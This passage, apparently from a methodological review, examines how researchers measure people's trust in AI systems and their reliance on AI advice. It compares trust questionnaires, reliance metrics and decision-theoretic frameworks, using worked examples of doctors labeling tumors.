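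They also report the SRMR, which reflects the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies, and the CFI, which compares the model's fit with that of a model in which the items are unrelated. The top row shows the cutoffs they chose.

| Model | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for good fit | below .06 | .08 or less | .95 or more |
| Jian, one factor, 12 items | .157 | .085 | .887 |
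| Jian, trust and distrust, 10 items | .110 | .053 | .961 |
| Hoffman, one factor, 8 items | .073 | .021 | .986 |

The one-factor model of the Jian scale misses all three fit cutoffs. For the two-factor model, Scharowski and colleagues dropped item 4, which was related about equally to both factors, and item 12, on familiarity, which had little in common with the other items and had looked doubtful since 1998. The two-factor model fits better, but its RMSEA is still nearly twice the cutoff. Part of the improvement may come from removing two bad items rather than from separating trust and distrust. When they analyzed each video separately, the two-factor model fitted reasonably well only for the bad chatbot.

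The Hoffman scale did better. Its RMSEA was slightly too high overall, but it met every cutoff for three of the four videos. Scharowski and colleagues describe an earlier study, from 2023, in which Perrig and two co-authors also found it the better of the two, but both scales needed items removed before they fitted acceptably. Participants in that study used an AI that estimated property prices and worked well, so the study didn't show how the scales perform with untrustworthy systems.

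Cronbach's alpha was .95 for the Hoffman scale, .96 for Jian's trust items and .86 for the distrust items. The first two values exceed the recommended maximum, probably because people who call an AI dependable nearly always call it reliable too. Pooling good and bad systems in the analysis also inflated the values. Ratings on every trust item drop when the chatbot gives nonsensical answers, so the items correlate more strongly in the pooled data than they would among people judging one system.

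Scharowski and colleagues recommend the Hoffman scale for measuring only trust. For the Jian scale, they advise dropping items 4 and 12, scoring trust and distrust separately, and checking the fit in each new study. A study of 40 doctors is too small for that check, so they suggest that researchers with small samples share their data for others to combine.

### When two trust scales disagree

Jian's trust items correlated at .93 with the Hoffman scale. This is weaker evidence of convergent validity than such a high correlation would normally be, because one scale was partly based on the other, participants completed both in the same sitting, and they had just watched either a very good or a very bad system.

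The Jian scale agreed less well with a more independent scale, which Chancey and colleagues had adapted from an older questionnaire to fit Lee and See's theory. In that theory, trust rests on a system's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) analyzed data from earlier experiments that had used both scales. They used a multilevel analysis, which separates differences between people from differences within one person's answers, and found that the scales were only weakly related. They suggest using the scales to measure different characteristics of trust.

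This matters for research on explanations because explanations mostly tell users about process, which Jian's items hardly cover. An explanation could convince a doctor that the tumor program reasons sensibly without changing her Jian score, and a researcher who used only the Jian scale would report no effect on "trust". Because the two scales measure different things, their results should not be averaged.

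A Jian score is also hard to interpret on its own. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original scale is skewed toward positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. If the bias raises everyone's score equally, a comparison between doctors with and without explanations is still fair. But an average of 4.8 on a scale with a midpoint of 4 would not be enough for a hospital to conclude that its doctors trust a program.

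### Predicting what people say they would do

McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, evaluated the Jian scale more favorably after four online studies. In the first, 270 people read a short written scenario about a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app. The system performed either well or badly. For all three systems, trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher when the system performed well.

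The second study, also with 270 people, used a flight-booking app instead of the diagnosis app. It varied the system's integrity, meaning whether the system operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. The differences were about as large, from 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, so the scale responds to integrity as well as competence.

Participants also rated how far they agreed with statements about their intentions, such as "I would follow the system's recommendation." Trust scores predicted these intentions better than age, gender, education, the version of the vignette or a general tendency to trust people or machines. Together, these predictors explained more than 70% of the variance in intentions.

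That figure may reflect consistent answering more than what trust leads people to do, because participants stated their intentions in the same survey, right after rating their trust. Someone who has just agreed that she can trust a system would contradict herself by saying she would not follow its recommendation. The two sets of items are also close in meaning, which makes similar answers more likely.

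McGrath and colleagues then made a three-item version for studies that need to measure trust repeatedly without interrupting people much. Respondents say whether they are confident in the AI assistant, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it. In the third and fourth studies, with 182 and 180 people, scores on this short version distinguished between good and bad systems and predicted intentions about as well as all 12 items. Scores also varied with the system's integrity, even though none of the three items mentions it.

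These later studies also used vignettes, so none of the four observed anyone using a system. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on their intentions and call for studies of actual behavior. They chose the three items partly because these correlated well with intentions in the first two studies, so the short version was already likely to correlate with intentions when they tested it on new participants. Its alpha of .97 suggests that the three items are nearly redundant. That may be acceptable for a quick check every few minutes, but the short version has no distrust items.

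The two research teams give opposite advice on scoring. McGrath and colleagues also found separate trust and distrust factors, but they averaged all 12 items into one score. They argue that the scale's high internal consistency suggests the items measure a similar construct. Cortina's calculation undermines this inference, and a single score makes sense only if the two factors aren't real.

### Is distrust more than low trust?

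Suppose two doctors fill in the ten-item Jian scale, which has six trust items and four distrust items. One received the tumor program yesterday and has little basis for confidence and no reason for suspicion, so she rates each trust item 2 out of 7 and each distrust item 1. The other has used it for a year and has learned to trust it on sharp images and distrust it on blurred ones. She rates every item 4. If the researcher reverses the distrust items and averages all ten, both doctors score 4.0, although the new doctor needs information about the program and the experienced one may already be well calibrated.

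Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, present the case for treating trust and distrust as separate constructs. Some theorists associate trust with calm and hope, and distrust with fear and skepticism. They also hold that trust lets people accept a risk, while distrust makes them protect themselves against it. The two can exist at once, as they did between Roosevelt and Stalin during the Second World War, or when a user trusts a chatbot to write an email but distrusts its code.

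Jian and colleagues studied how students associate words with trust and distrust. The words the students linked to trust were the ones they least linked to distrust (r = −.95 for automated systems), and Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. But words with opposite meanings can both apply in one situation, as when someone has a hot drink in a cold room. The correlation therefore doesn't establish whether one person can both trust and distrust a system, because the study did not measure attitudes.

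The main argument against treating trust and distrust as two constructs is that the questionnaire itself may create the second factor. All of Jian's trust items are positive and all of the distrust items are negative. Respondents who don't notice the change of direction agree with both kinds, and so do some careful respondents who misunderstand the negative wording or have no strong opinion. Scharowski and Perrig cite a finding that a scale measuring one construct can appear to measure two if just 10% of respondents are careless. The positive and negative items of the System Usability Scale also formed separate factors, but researchers recommended a single score because nothing in the theory of usability corresponds to the split.

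Habitual agreement is a particular worry for trust questionnaires. *Who's a yea-sayer* (2022) found that people who tend to trust others also tend to agree with questionnaire items on many topics. Such people could agree both that an AI is reliable and that it is deceptive, which would make them appear to have high trust and high distrust at the same time.

The large video study doesn't settle whether distrust is just trust reversed, as Scharowski and colleagues admit. Trust and distrust correlated at −.67, but much of that came from the contrast between good and bad systems. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, the correlation among people who watched the same video was roughly −.4, which is weak for two ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues also point out that trust correlated at .40 with positive feelings, while distrust correlated at only −.14 with them. For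 negative feelings, the correlations were .46 for distrust and −.32 for trust. If distrust were just trust reversed, the two correlations in each pair should be about the same size with opposite signs.

But a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items could produce all of these results. People who agree with everything score high on trust, distrust, positive feelings and negative feelings. This pushes every correlation upward, which weakens the negative ones and strengthens the positive ones. The study's attention checks make carelessness a less likely explanation, but attentive people can still be inclined to agree.

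A better test would separate the wording of an item from its content, for example with items like these:

| | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| About trust | The AI is reliable | The AI is unreliable |
| About distrust | The AI is honest with me | The AI is deceptive |

If "unreliable" groups with "reliable" and "honest" with "deceptive", the factors reflect the items' content, which supports two constructs. If "unreliable" groups with "deceptive" instead, the factors reflect the wording. The researcher should also mix the order of the items, because the Jian scale puts all the distrust items first.

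If trust and distrust are separate constructs, they should also have different causes and effects. Scharowski and colleagues suggest that explanations might raise trust while certification labels reduce distrust, which an experiment could test by giving people one, the other, both or neither. Another study could test whether, among doctors with equal trust scores, the more distrustful ones double-check the labels the program assigns more often. It would have to count the checks rather than ask the doctors about them, because a tendency to agree with questionnaire statements would again affect their answers.

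Until someone runs such tests, calculating separate scores is safer, because readers cannot distinguish a new user from a wary one if an article reports only the combined score. Researchers who have both scores can still combine them later.

### Do explanations go with higher trust?

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, selected from 1,305 search results. The average correlation between explainability and trust was .196 (95% confidence interval .174 to .218), which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The paper also gives the correlation as .194, and it calls the relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, though it is weak by the paper's own thresholds.

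The studies' results also varied widely, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Given the reported spread, the true correlation could range from about zero to nearly .4, depending on the study. The average is therefore a poor guide to what to expect from saliency maps in a hospital. Atf and Lewis also pool experiments that gave explanations to only some participants with surveys that correlated ratings of explainability with ratings of trust. In such surveys, people who like a system may simply rate it highly on both.

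Atf and Lewis are also unclear about which studies they included. They write that they excluded qualitative and mixed studies that did not report statistics, but also that only 60 of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, while the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Those 30 may have reported some statistics, but Atf and Lewis don't explain how interviews yielded a correlation with trust. If a third of the correlations don't come from trust scales, the average combines even more kinds of "trust" than the questionnaires measure.

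A larger correlation would not necessarily be better, because the 90 studies covered systems of varying quality, and an explanation of a bad system should lower trust in it. To find out whether explanations produce appropriate trust, a meta-analysis would have to record each system's quality and calculate separate correlations for trustworthy and untrustworthy systems.

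## Measuring reliance from behavior

Reliance is acting on a system's advice, so researchers can measure it by recording what people decide. It can differ from reported trust. A doctor may give the tumor program a high trust score and still overrule it, or distrust it but follow it because she is short of time. It is harder to measure what the advice contributed to a decision. If the program labels a tumor type 3 and the doctor writes down type 3, she may have followed the program or reached the same conclusion herself.

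### The judge-advisor procedure

Most researchers measure reliance by asking each person for two decisions, one made alone and a final one made after seeing the AI's advice. The final decision may be the same as the first. This procedure comes from psychological research on advice between people, where the "judge" makes the decision and the "advisor" only recommends. Here, the AI is the advisor.

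*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, is a typical example. Participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction with two possible answers and rated their confidence on a 7-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to select the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction again and rated their confidence again.

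The alternative is a concurrent design, in which people see the case and the advice together and decide once. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer this design because many real decisions don't include an independent first step, and because people may cling to their first answer. A concurrent study can measure how often people follow correct and incorrect advice, but it can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Adding a control group that gets no advice would show how much advice changes accuracy on average, but not which decisions it changed.

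*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty asked participants for a first decision and four used a concurrent design, so at least two did both.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Three common measures describe how much people use advice:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions

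switch rate = decisions changed to match the advice / decisions where the first answer differed from the advice

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Weight of advice is for numerical answers. If someone values an apartment at $400,000, the AI says $500,000 and the final estimate is $450,000, the weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. The measure is undefined if the first estimate already equals the advice. (The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down.)

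None of the three formulas includes the correct answer. Suppose two doctors each label 100 tumors as type 2 or type 3, and each initially disagrees with the program on 20, of which the program is right on ten. The first doctor switches to the program's label on the ten where it is right, and the second on the ten where it is wrong. Neither changes any other label, so both have an agreement rate of 90% and a switch rate of 50%. But the first doctor gets all 20 disputed tumors right, and the second gets all 20 wrong. Similarly, the weight of advice is 0.5 whether the apartment is worth $400,000 or $500,000.

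### Eight combinations and three views

To judge whether reliance was appropriate, researchers must know which answers were right. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views on how to label them.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
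|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
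| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies use the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. It works without a first decision, but it treats the first and fifth rows alike. In the first row, the doctor had made a mistake before she saw any advice, and the program failed to correct it. In the fifth, the program's advice led her to abandon a correct diagnosis.

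Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider this difference ethically important and introduced the appropriateness view to capture it. This view, which ten studies in the review use, counts only the four rows in which only the person or only the AI was right at the start. When the person and the AI agree from the start and the answer stays the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves out cases of initial agreement for the same reason. If the person changes an answer that the AI also gave, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word.

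The appropriateness view leaves out these rows, so it doesn't count the harm done when an unsure doctor becomes certain of a wrong label because the program agrees with her. Confidence ratings before and after the advice can reveal this harm.

The view also works less well for tasks with more than two possible answers. With five tumor types, the doctor might say type 2 and the program type 4 when the correct answer is type 3. If she switches to type 4, she has relied on bad advice, but the case falls in the first row and doesn't count.

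The dominance view comes from a 2023 paper by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, and two studies in the review use it. It covers all eight rows and looks at whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. Its labels are confusing because "beneficial over-reliance" means switching to a correct answer, while most researchers use "over-reliance" only for following incorrect advice.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

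Schemmer and colleagues turned their four rows into two measures:

relative AI reliance = correct switches / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct refusals / all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The first measures how well people accept help, and the second how well they resist bad advice.

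In an invented study, doctors label 100 tumors as type 2 or type 3. Before the doctors see the program's advice, they and the program are both right on 50 tumors and both wrong on 10. Only the program is right on another 20, and only the doctors are right on the remaining 20, so each has an accuracy of 70%. One group of doctors sees fluent written rationales, and another sees saliency maps that are hard to read. No doctor changes a label that matches the program's.

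| | Written rationales | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switches (of 20) | 18 | 8 |
| Correct refusals (of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | **0.90** | **0.40** |
| **Relative self-reliance** | **0.40** | **0.90** |
| Switch rate | 75% | 25% |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 70% |
| Final accuracy | 76% | 76% |

The doctors with rationales accept too much bad advice, while the doctors with saliency maps reject too much good advice, so the two designs need opposite changes. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this difference because it is the same for both designs. The switch and agreement rates show that the groups behave differently, but not which mistake each group makes.

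The same data also give three different rates of over-reliance for the rationales. These doctors switched to an incorrect label 12 times, which is 60% of the 20 cases where they had been right and the program wrong. The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis divides the 12 switches by all 40 initial disagreements, which gives 30%. The traditional view adds the ten cases where both were wrong from the start and divides the total of 22 by all 30 pieces of incorrect advice, which gives 73%. Over-reliance rates from different articles are therefore comparable only if the articles used the same formula.

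Cabitza and colleagues use odds ratios. For N cases:

detrimental algorithmic aversion = [wrong refusals / (N − wrong refusals)] / [correct switches / (N − correct switches)]

automation bias = [wrong switches / (N − wrong switches)] / [correct refusals / (N − correct refusals)]

Values above 1 are bad for both ratios. The rationales score 0.09 for aversion and 1.57 for automation bias, and the saliency maps score the reverse. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, note that these ratios measure the same effects as the two relative measures. For example, an aversion ratio below 1 always corresponds to a relative AI reliance above 0.5. They chose the relative measures for their study because those are easier to interpret.

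### The decision-theoretic framework

All of these measures rate a decision by its outcome. Suppose the program is nearly always right about sharp images. A doctor who follows it on a sharp image makes a sensible choice, but if the program is wrong about that image, the choice counts as over-reliance under the usual definitions.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, add that the usual definition can lead to contradictory conclusions. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow the advice more. But many of their errors come from accepting incorrect advice, which suggests they should follow it less.

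Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own answer. In a task with two possible answers, this is the switch rate. They compare real people with a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's advice, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would, and under-reliance means following it less often.

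The framework uses four scores:

- **Rational baseline (R₀):** the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better
- **Rational benchmark (R):** the ideal decision-maker's expected score when choosing case by case
- **Mis-reliant benchmark (Rₘ):** the best score the ideal decision-maker could get if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person does
- **Behavioral performance (B):** the real person's score

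Two losses follow from these:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by R − R₀ gives it as a share of what a person could gain by choosing well between the two answers.

In the invented study, suppose that 20 of the 40 disputed images are sharp and 20 are blurred. The program is right on 16 of the sharp images and four of the blurred ones, and sharpness is the only clue to whether it is right. An ideal doctor would follow the program on sharp images and keep her own label on blurred ones. She would get 32 disputed cases right, plus the 50 that the doctors and the program both labeled correctly from the start, so R is 82. R₀ is 70, since the doctors and the program each score 70 alone.

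The doctors with rationales followed the program on 30 disputed images. The best way to choose those 30 is to take all 20 sharp images and any ten blurred ones, which gives an expected 26 correct answers and an Rₘ of 76. The doctors' real score is also 76, so their discrimination loss is zero. A third group sees similar examples. They follow the program on 20 disputed images, which is the ideal number, but make only 13 correct switches and 13 correct refusals.

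| | Written rationales | Saliency maps | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance (ideal: 50%) | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 76 | 76 | 82 |
| Real score | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Reliance loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three groups miss half of the possible gain. The first two might improve if they learned how often the program is right when they disagree with it. The third group already follows the program often enough but needs help noticing when an image is too blurred.

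The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with photographs or texts. One method assumes the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen all the known answers. In the example, this would raise R from 82 to 90 and the third group's discrimination loss from 0.5 to 0.7, because it counts unpredictable errors against the doctors. A more cautious method groups similar cases and assumes the ideal decision-maker knows only how often the AI is right in each group of cases. Guo and colleagues used the first method for their main results and report that the second supported the same conclusions.

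They reanalyzed three earlier experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. The participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

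In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's study on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' opinions. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. Reliance loss was similar whether participants saw the AI's accuracy or a heat map, but discrimination loss was lower with the accuracy figure. This suggests that telling people the AI's overall accuracy can do more than correct how often they follow it. Guo and colleagues expect that a change aimed at one loss will usually affect the other.

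In this framework, explanations can only bring real people closer to the benchmark, because the ideal decision-maker already knows how the case and the advice relate to the truth, and an explanation would not change her choice. The framework also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't yet suit numerical estimates, where people often settle on something in between.

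### How explanation styles change reliance

Casolin and colleagues used the judge-advisor procedure with 274 people, who identified the birds in 12 photographs using a reference picture of each species. The AI was right on seven photographs. Its explanations highlighted image features, showed two similar training images, or did both. A control group received no explanation.

| Explanation | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
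|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

The two groups that saw examples, taken together, had significantly higher relative AI reliance than the group that saw only highlighted features, and significantly lower relative self-reliance than the group with no explanation. Casolin and colleagues describe the first result as more appropriate reliance on the AI. The two results together look more like a general tendency to follow the AI, since people who saw examples accepted more of both the good and the bad advice. Final accuracy was no higher with any of the explanations than without them.

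In the second part of the study, the same people used explanations to predict the AI's answer for four new photographs. When the AI was wrong and the explanations were high quality, people who saw examples correctly predicted its answer 34 percentage points more often than those who saw only highlighted features. Some may simply have read the species off the example pictures. Earlier in the study, though, examples had made people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes, as the visible price formula did in the apartment experiments.

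An earlier experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, with 200 participants, found that highlighting features raised relative AI reliance without significantly changing relative self-reliance. In the bird study, relative AI reliance was slightly lower with highlighted features, but the difference was not significant. Casolin and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain why the results differ, because the earlier study used texts and only two possible answers.

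Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used a concurrent design in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether 16 used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. An AI combined each car's photographs and technical specifications into one verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only this verdict, while others also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications. Half of each group also received written explanations.

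| What participants saw | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues call the last column "appropriate reliance". In a concurrent task with two answers, it equals accuracy, because a person can be right only by following correct advice or rejecting incorrect advice.

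Accuracy rose by 5.1 points from the first row to the last, mostly because people followed the AI more often, not because they got better at spotting errors. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an AI is right more often than not, accuracy can rise just because people follow it more. If it is right on seven of ten cases, someone who always follows it scores 70% and someone who never does scores 30%. In the car study, people in the first group followed 64.9% of the advice and people in the last group followed 74.1%. If they had chosen the extra advice to follow at random, accuracy would still have risen by 4.6 points, nearly the whole gain.

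When the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, participants who saw them followed more of the correct advice than those who didn't (80% vs. 71%) but rejected less of the incorrect advice (25% vs. 38%). They seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference.

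Because participants decided only once, nobody can calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance for this study. Some people whose answers matched correct advice would have given the same answers without it.

### Limits of the behavioral measures

The relative measures use only cases where either the person or the AI is right, but not both, and these can be scarce. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 images, only eight would test whether she resists bad advice and 18 whether she accepts good advice. In the bird study, each participant probably had about three cases of each kind, so one changed answer could move an individual score by a third. Researchers can choose more cases that the AI gets wrong, but people who see many failures may rely on it less than they would in ordinary use.

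Pooling everyone's cases gives a larger sample, but people who are bad at the task contribute more cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, so their habits dominate relative AI reliance. Casolin and colleagues therefore calculated each person's score separately and averaged the scores. They assigned 50% to anyone with no informative cases, whose score would otherwise be zero divided by zero. This pulls a group's average toward 50%, especially in groups with many such people.

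Asking for a first decision can also change the behavior under study. The doctor may defend a label because she has already committed to it, or she may look at the image more carefully than she would with the program's label in front of her. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues compared both procedures in the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who decided first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw the advice at once. An explanation that works after a first decision may therefore work differently in a hospital where the label appears together with the image. Researchers can instead have people work through all the cases alone and then repeat them with advice, although people may remember their earlier answers.

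Finally, the eight combinations leave out whether the explanation was right. Suppose the program correctly labels a tumor as type 3, but the saliency map highlights the ruler next to it. A doctor who rejects the label because of the ruler has used the explanation as its designers would want, yet her decision counts as under-reliance in the traditional view. If she accepts the label without noticing the ruler, that counts as appropriate reliance. Katelyn Morrison and colleagues extended the appropriateness view to cover such cases in a 2024 study of bird identification. Counting explanations as right or wrong doubles the eight combinations to 16, which leaves even fewer cases for each. The bird study by Casolin and colleagues included only two low-quality explanations among its 12 reliance trials, too few for a comparison.

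## How closely self-reports track reliance

Measuring reliance requires each person to make many decisions, while a trust questionnaire takes a few minutes. If trust scores predicted reliance well, researchers could often use the questionnaire instead.

Some researchers use "trust" to mean both an attitude and reliance. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments that set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed the AI in a hotel-review study, and concluded that heat maps and examples increased trust. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues gave people a questionnaire about a university admissions algorithm, and concluded that revealing its inner workings did not affect trust. These findings could both be right despite the apparent conflict, because the first study measured reliance and the second measured an attitude.

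Scharowski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues reported a similar mismatch in 2022, and Zana Buçinca and colleagues warned in 2020 that subjective ratings can mislead researchers who evaluate explanations. These papers don't show how large the mismatch usually is.

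### Correlations across people

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected studies that had measured both trust, with a questionnaire, and "dependence", which means using an automated system or acting on its recommendations. Her table lists 25 correlations between the two, from ten papers. They average .15, so trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. (Her discussion gives .13, and weighting her table by the number of participants gives about .17.)

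Suppose a hospital splits its doctors into a more trusting half and a less trusting half. If trust and reliance correlate at .15, about 55% of the more trusting doctors would rely on the tumor program more than the typical doctor does, compared with 45% of the less trusting ones. A doctor's trust score would therefore hardly help predict how much she relies on the program.

The correlations range from −.23 to .71, but the highest comes from a sample of six people, which is too small to make it statistically significant. Small samples can't explain all of the spread, because in the largest study, with 360 people, the correlation was .30 when the system automated less of the task and .09 when it automated more.

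The average is a rough estimate. Eleven of the 25 correlations come from two papers, and one paper reported a significant correlation but left out a non-significant one, which may have raised the average slightly. The papers are also about automation in general, and some date from the 1990s, so the link could be stronger or weaker for a chatbot that argues for its advice.

Patton found a closer link between trust and monitoring. People who trusted a system more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −.31, and she suggests that eye movements may be the best behavioral measure of trust. That average comes from two papers with 41 participants in total, which is enough to justify a larger study but not to replace questionnaires with eye trackers.

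### When the system improves

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also describe the average correlation between trust and dependence across people as quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Patton had found in her thesis that the two rise together in such experiments, but too few studies reported the figures she needed to compare the sizes of the two increases.

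Suppose an update makes the tumor program more accurate. Doctors' average trust rises by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of the program's labels they accept rises by 10 percentage points. A hospital that measured only trust and assumed acceptance rose by the same amount would overestimate the change in acceptance by a factor of two. That factor is only a rough guide, because it depends on how a researcher puts a rating and a percentage on the same scale.

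Trust and reliance rise together in these experiments even though they are barely correlated across people. This can happen because a better program can raise everyone's trust and reliance by similar amounts without changing how people rank on either. For example, the doctor who trusted the program most before the update may still be the one who overrules it most often.

### Conflicting figures from a fact-checking study

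*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show a stronger link between self-reported trust and reliance. In the study, 208 people assessed eight claims with a language model's help. The model gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. For each claim, participants chose either to use the model's prediction or to do more research. Afterward, they filled in a ten-item trust questionnaire.

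Across all participants, trust correlated at .425 with how often they used the AI's prediction, but the reported correlations within the three groups were negative (−.35, −.17 and −.35).

A pooled correlation can be positive when every group's correlation is negative, but only if the groups have very different averages. These groups had similar averages. Trust ranged from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and participants used the AI's prediction for 52% to 58% of claims, so the negative correlations would give a pooled correlation of roughly −.3.

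The minus signs might come from a coding mistake, such as treating "do more research" as the higher value in the group analysis. But reversing the signs would give a pooled correlation of about .3, and at most .36, so the figures would still be inconsistent. A positive link is more plausible, since participants with more trust also reported using the AI's explanations more and the underlying evidence less, but its size can't be known without reanalyzing the data.

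Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports the same correlations from the same 208 people, so it is not a second study. It usefully renames the questionnaire a measure of "subjective reliance". Four of the ten items are about depending on the AI's information or acting on it, and someone who has just used the AI's prediction for six out of eight claims is likely to agree that she would use its information. Even if the correlation of .425 is correct, it would partly reflect people describing what they had just done.

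### Trust reported just before a decision

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring trust before the behavior it was supposed to predict. Sixty laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and 20 doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms. The study used the judge-advisor procedure with a simulated AI that also gave its confidence level. After each final answer, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with what the participant did on the next problem.

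The correlation between participants' last trust rating and their switch rate was between .80 and .95. This is much higher than Patton's average of .15, but the two figures measure different things. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all participants' decisions by trust rating, calculated one switch rate for each rating, and correlated those rates with the ratings, giving more weight to ratings with more decisions. Averaging within each group removes most of the variation between individual decisions.

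Suppose, for example, that the switch rate rises steadily from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, and that people use all eleven ratings equally often. The correlation between ratings and switch rates is then 1.0. But if a researcher correlates the ratings with individual decisions, scored 1 for a switch and 0 for a refusal, the correlation is only about 0.25. Trust clearly affects the average switch rate in this example, but it predicts individual decisions poorly.

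Pooling all participants' decisions also mixes two patterns. Trusting people may switch more often than skeptical people, and the same person may switch more often when her trust is high. Analyzing each person's changes separately would show how much the second pattern contributes.

The results still give good reason to think that trust and reliance are related when researchers measure them close together. Trusting participants followed more of both the correct and the wrong advice, so higher trust scores went with less under-reliance and more over-reliance. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

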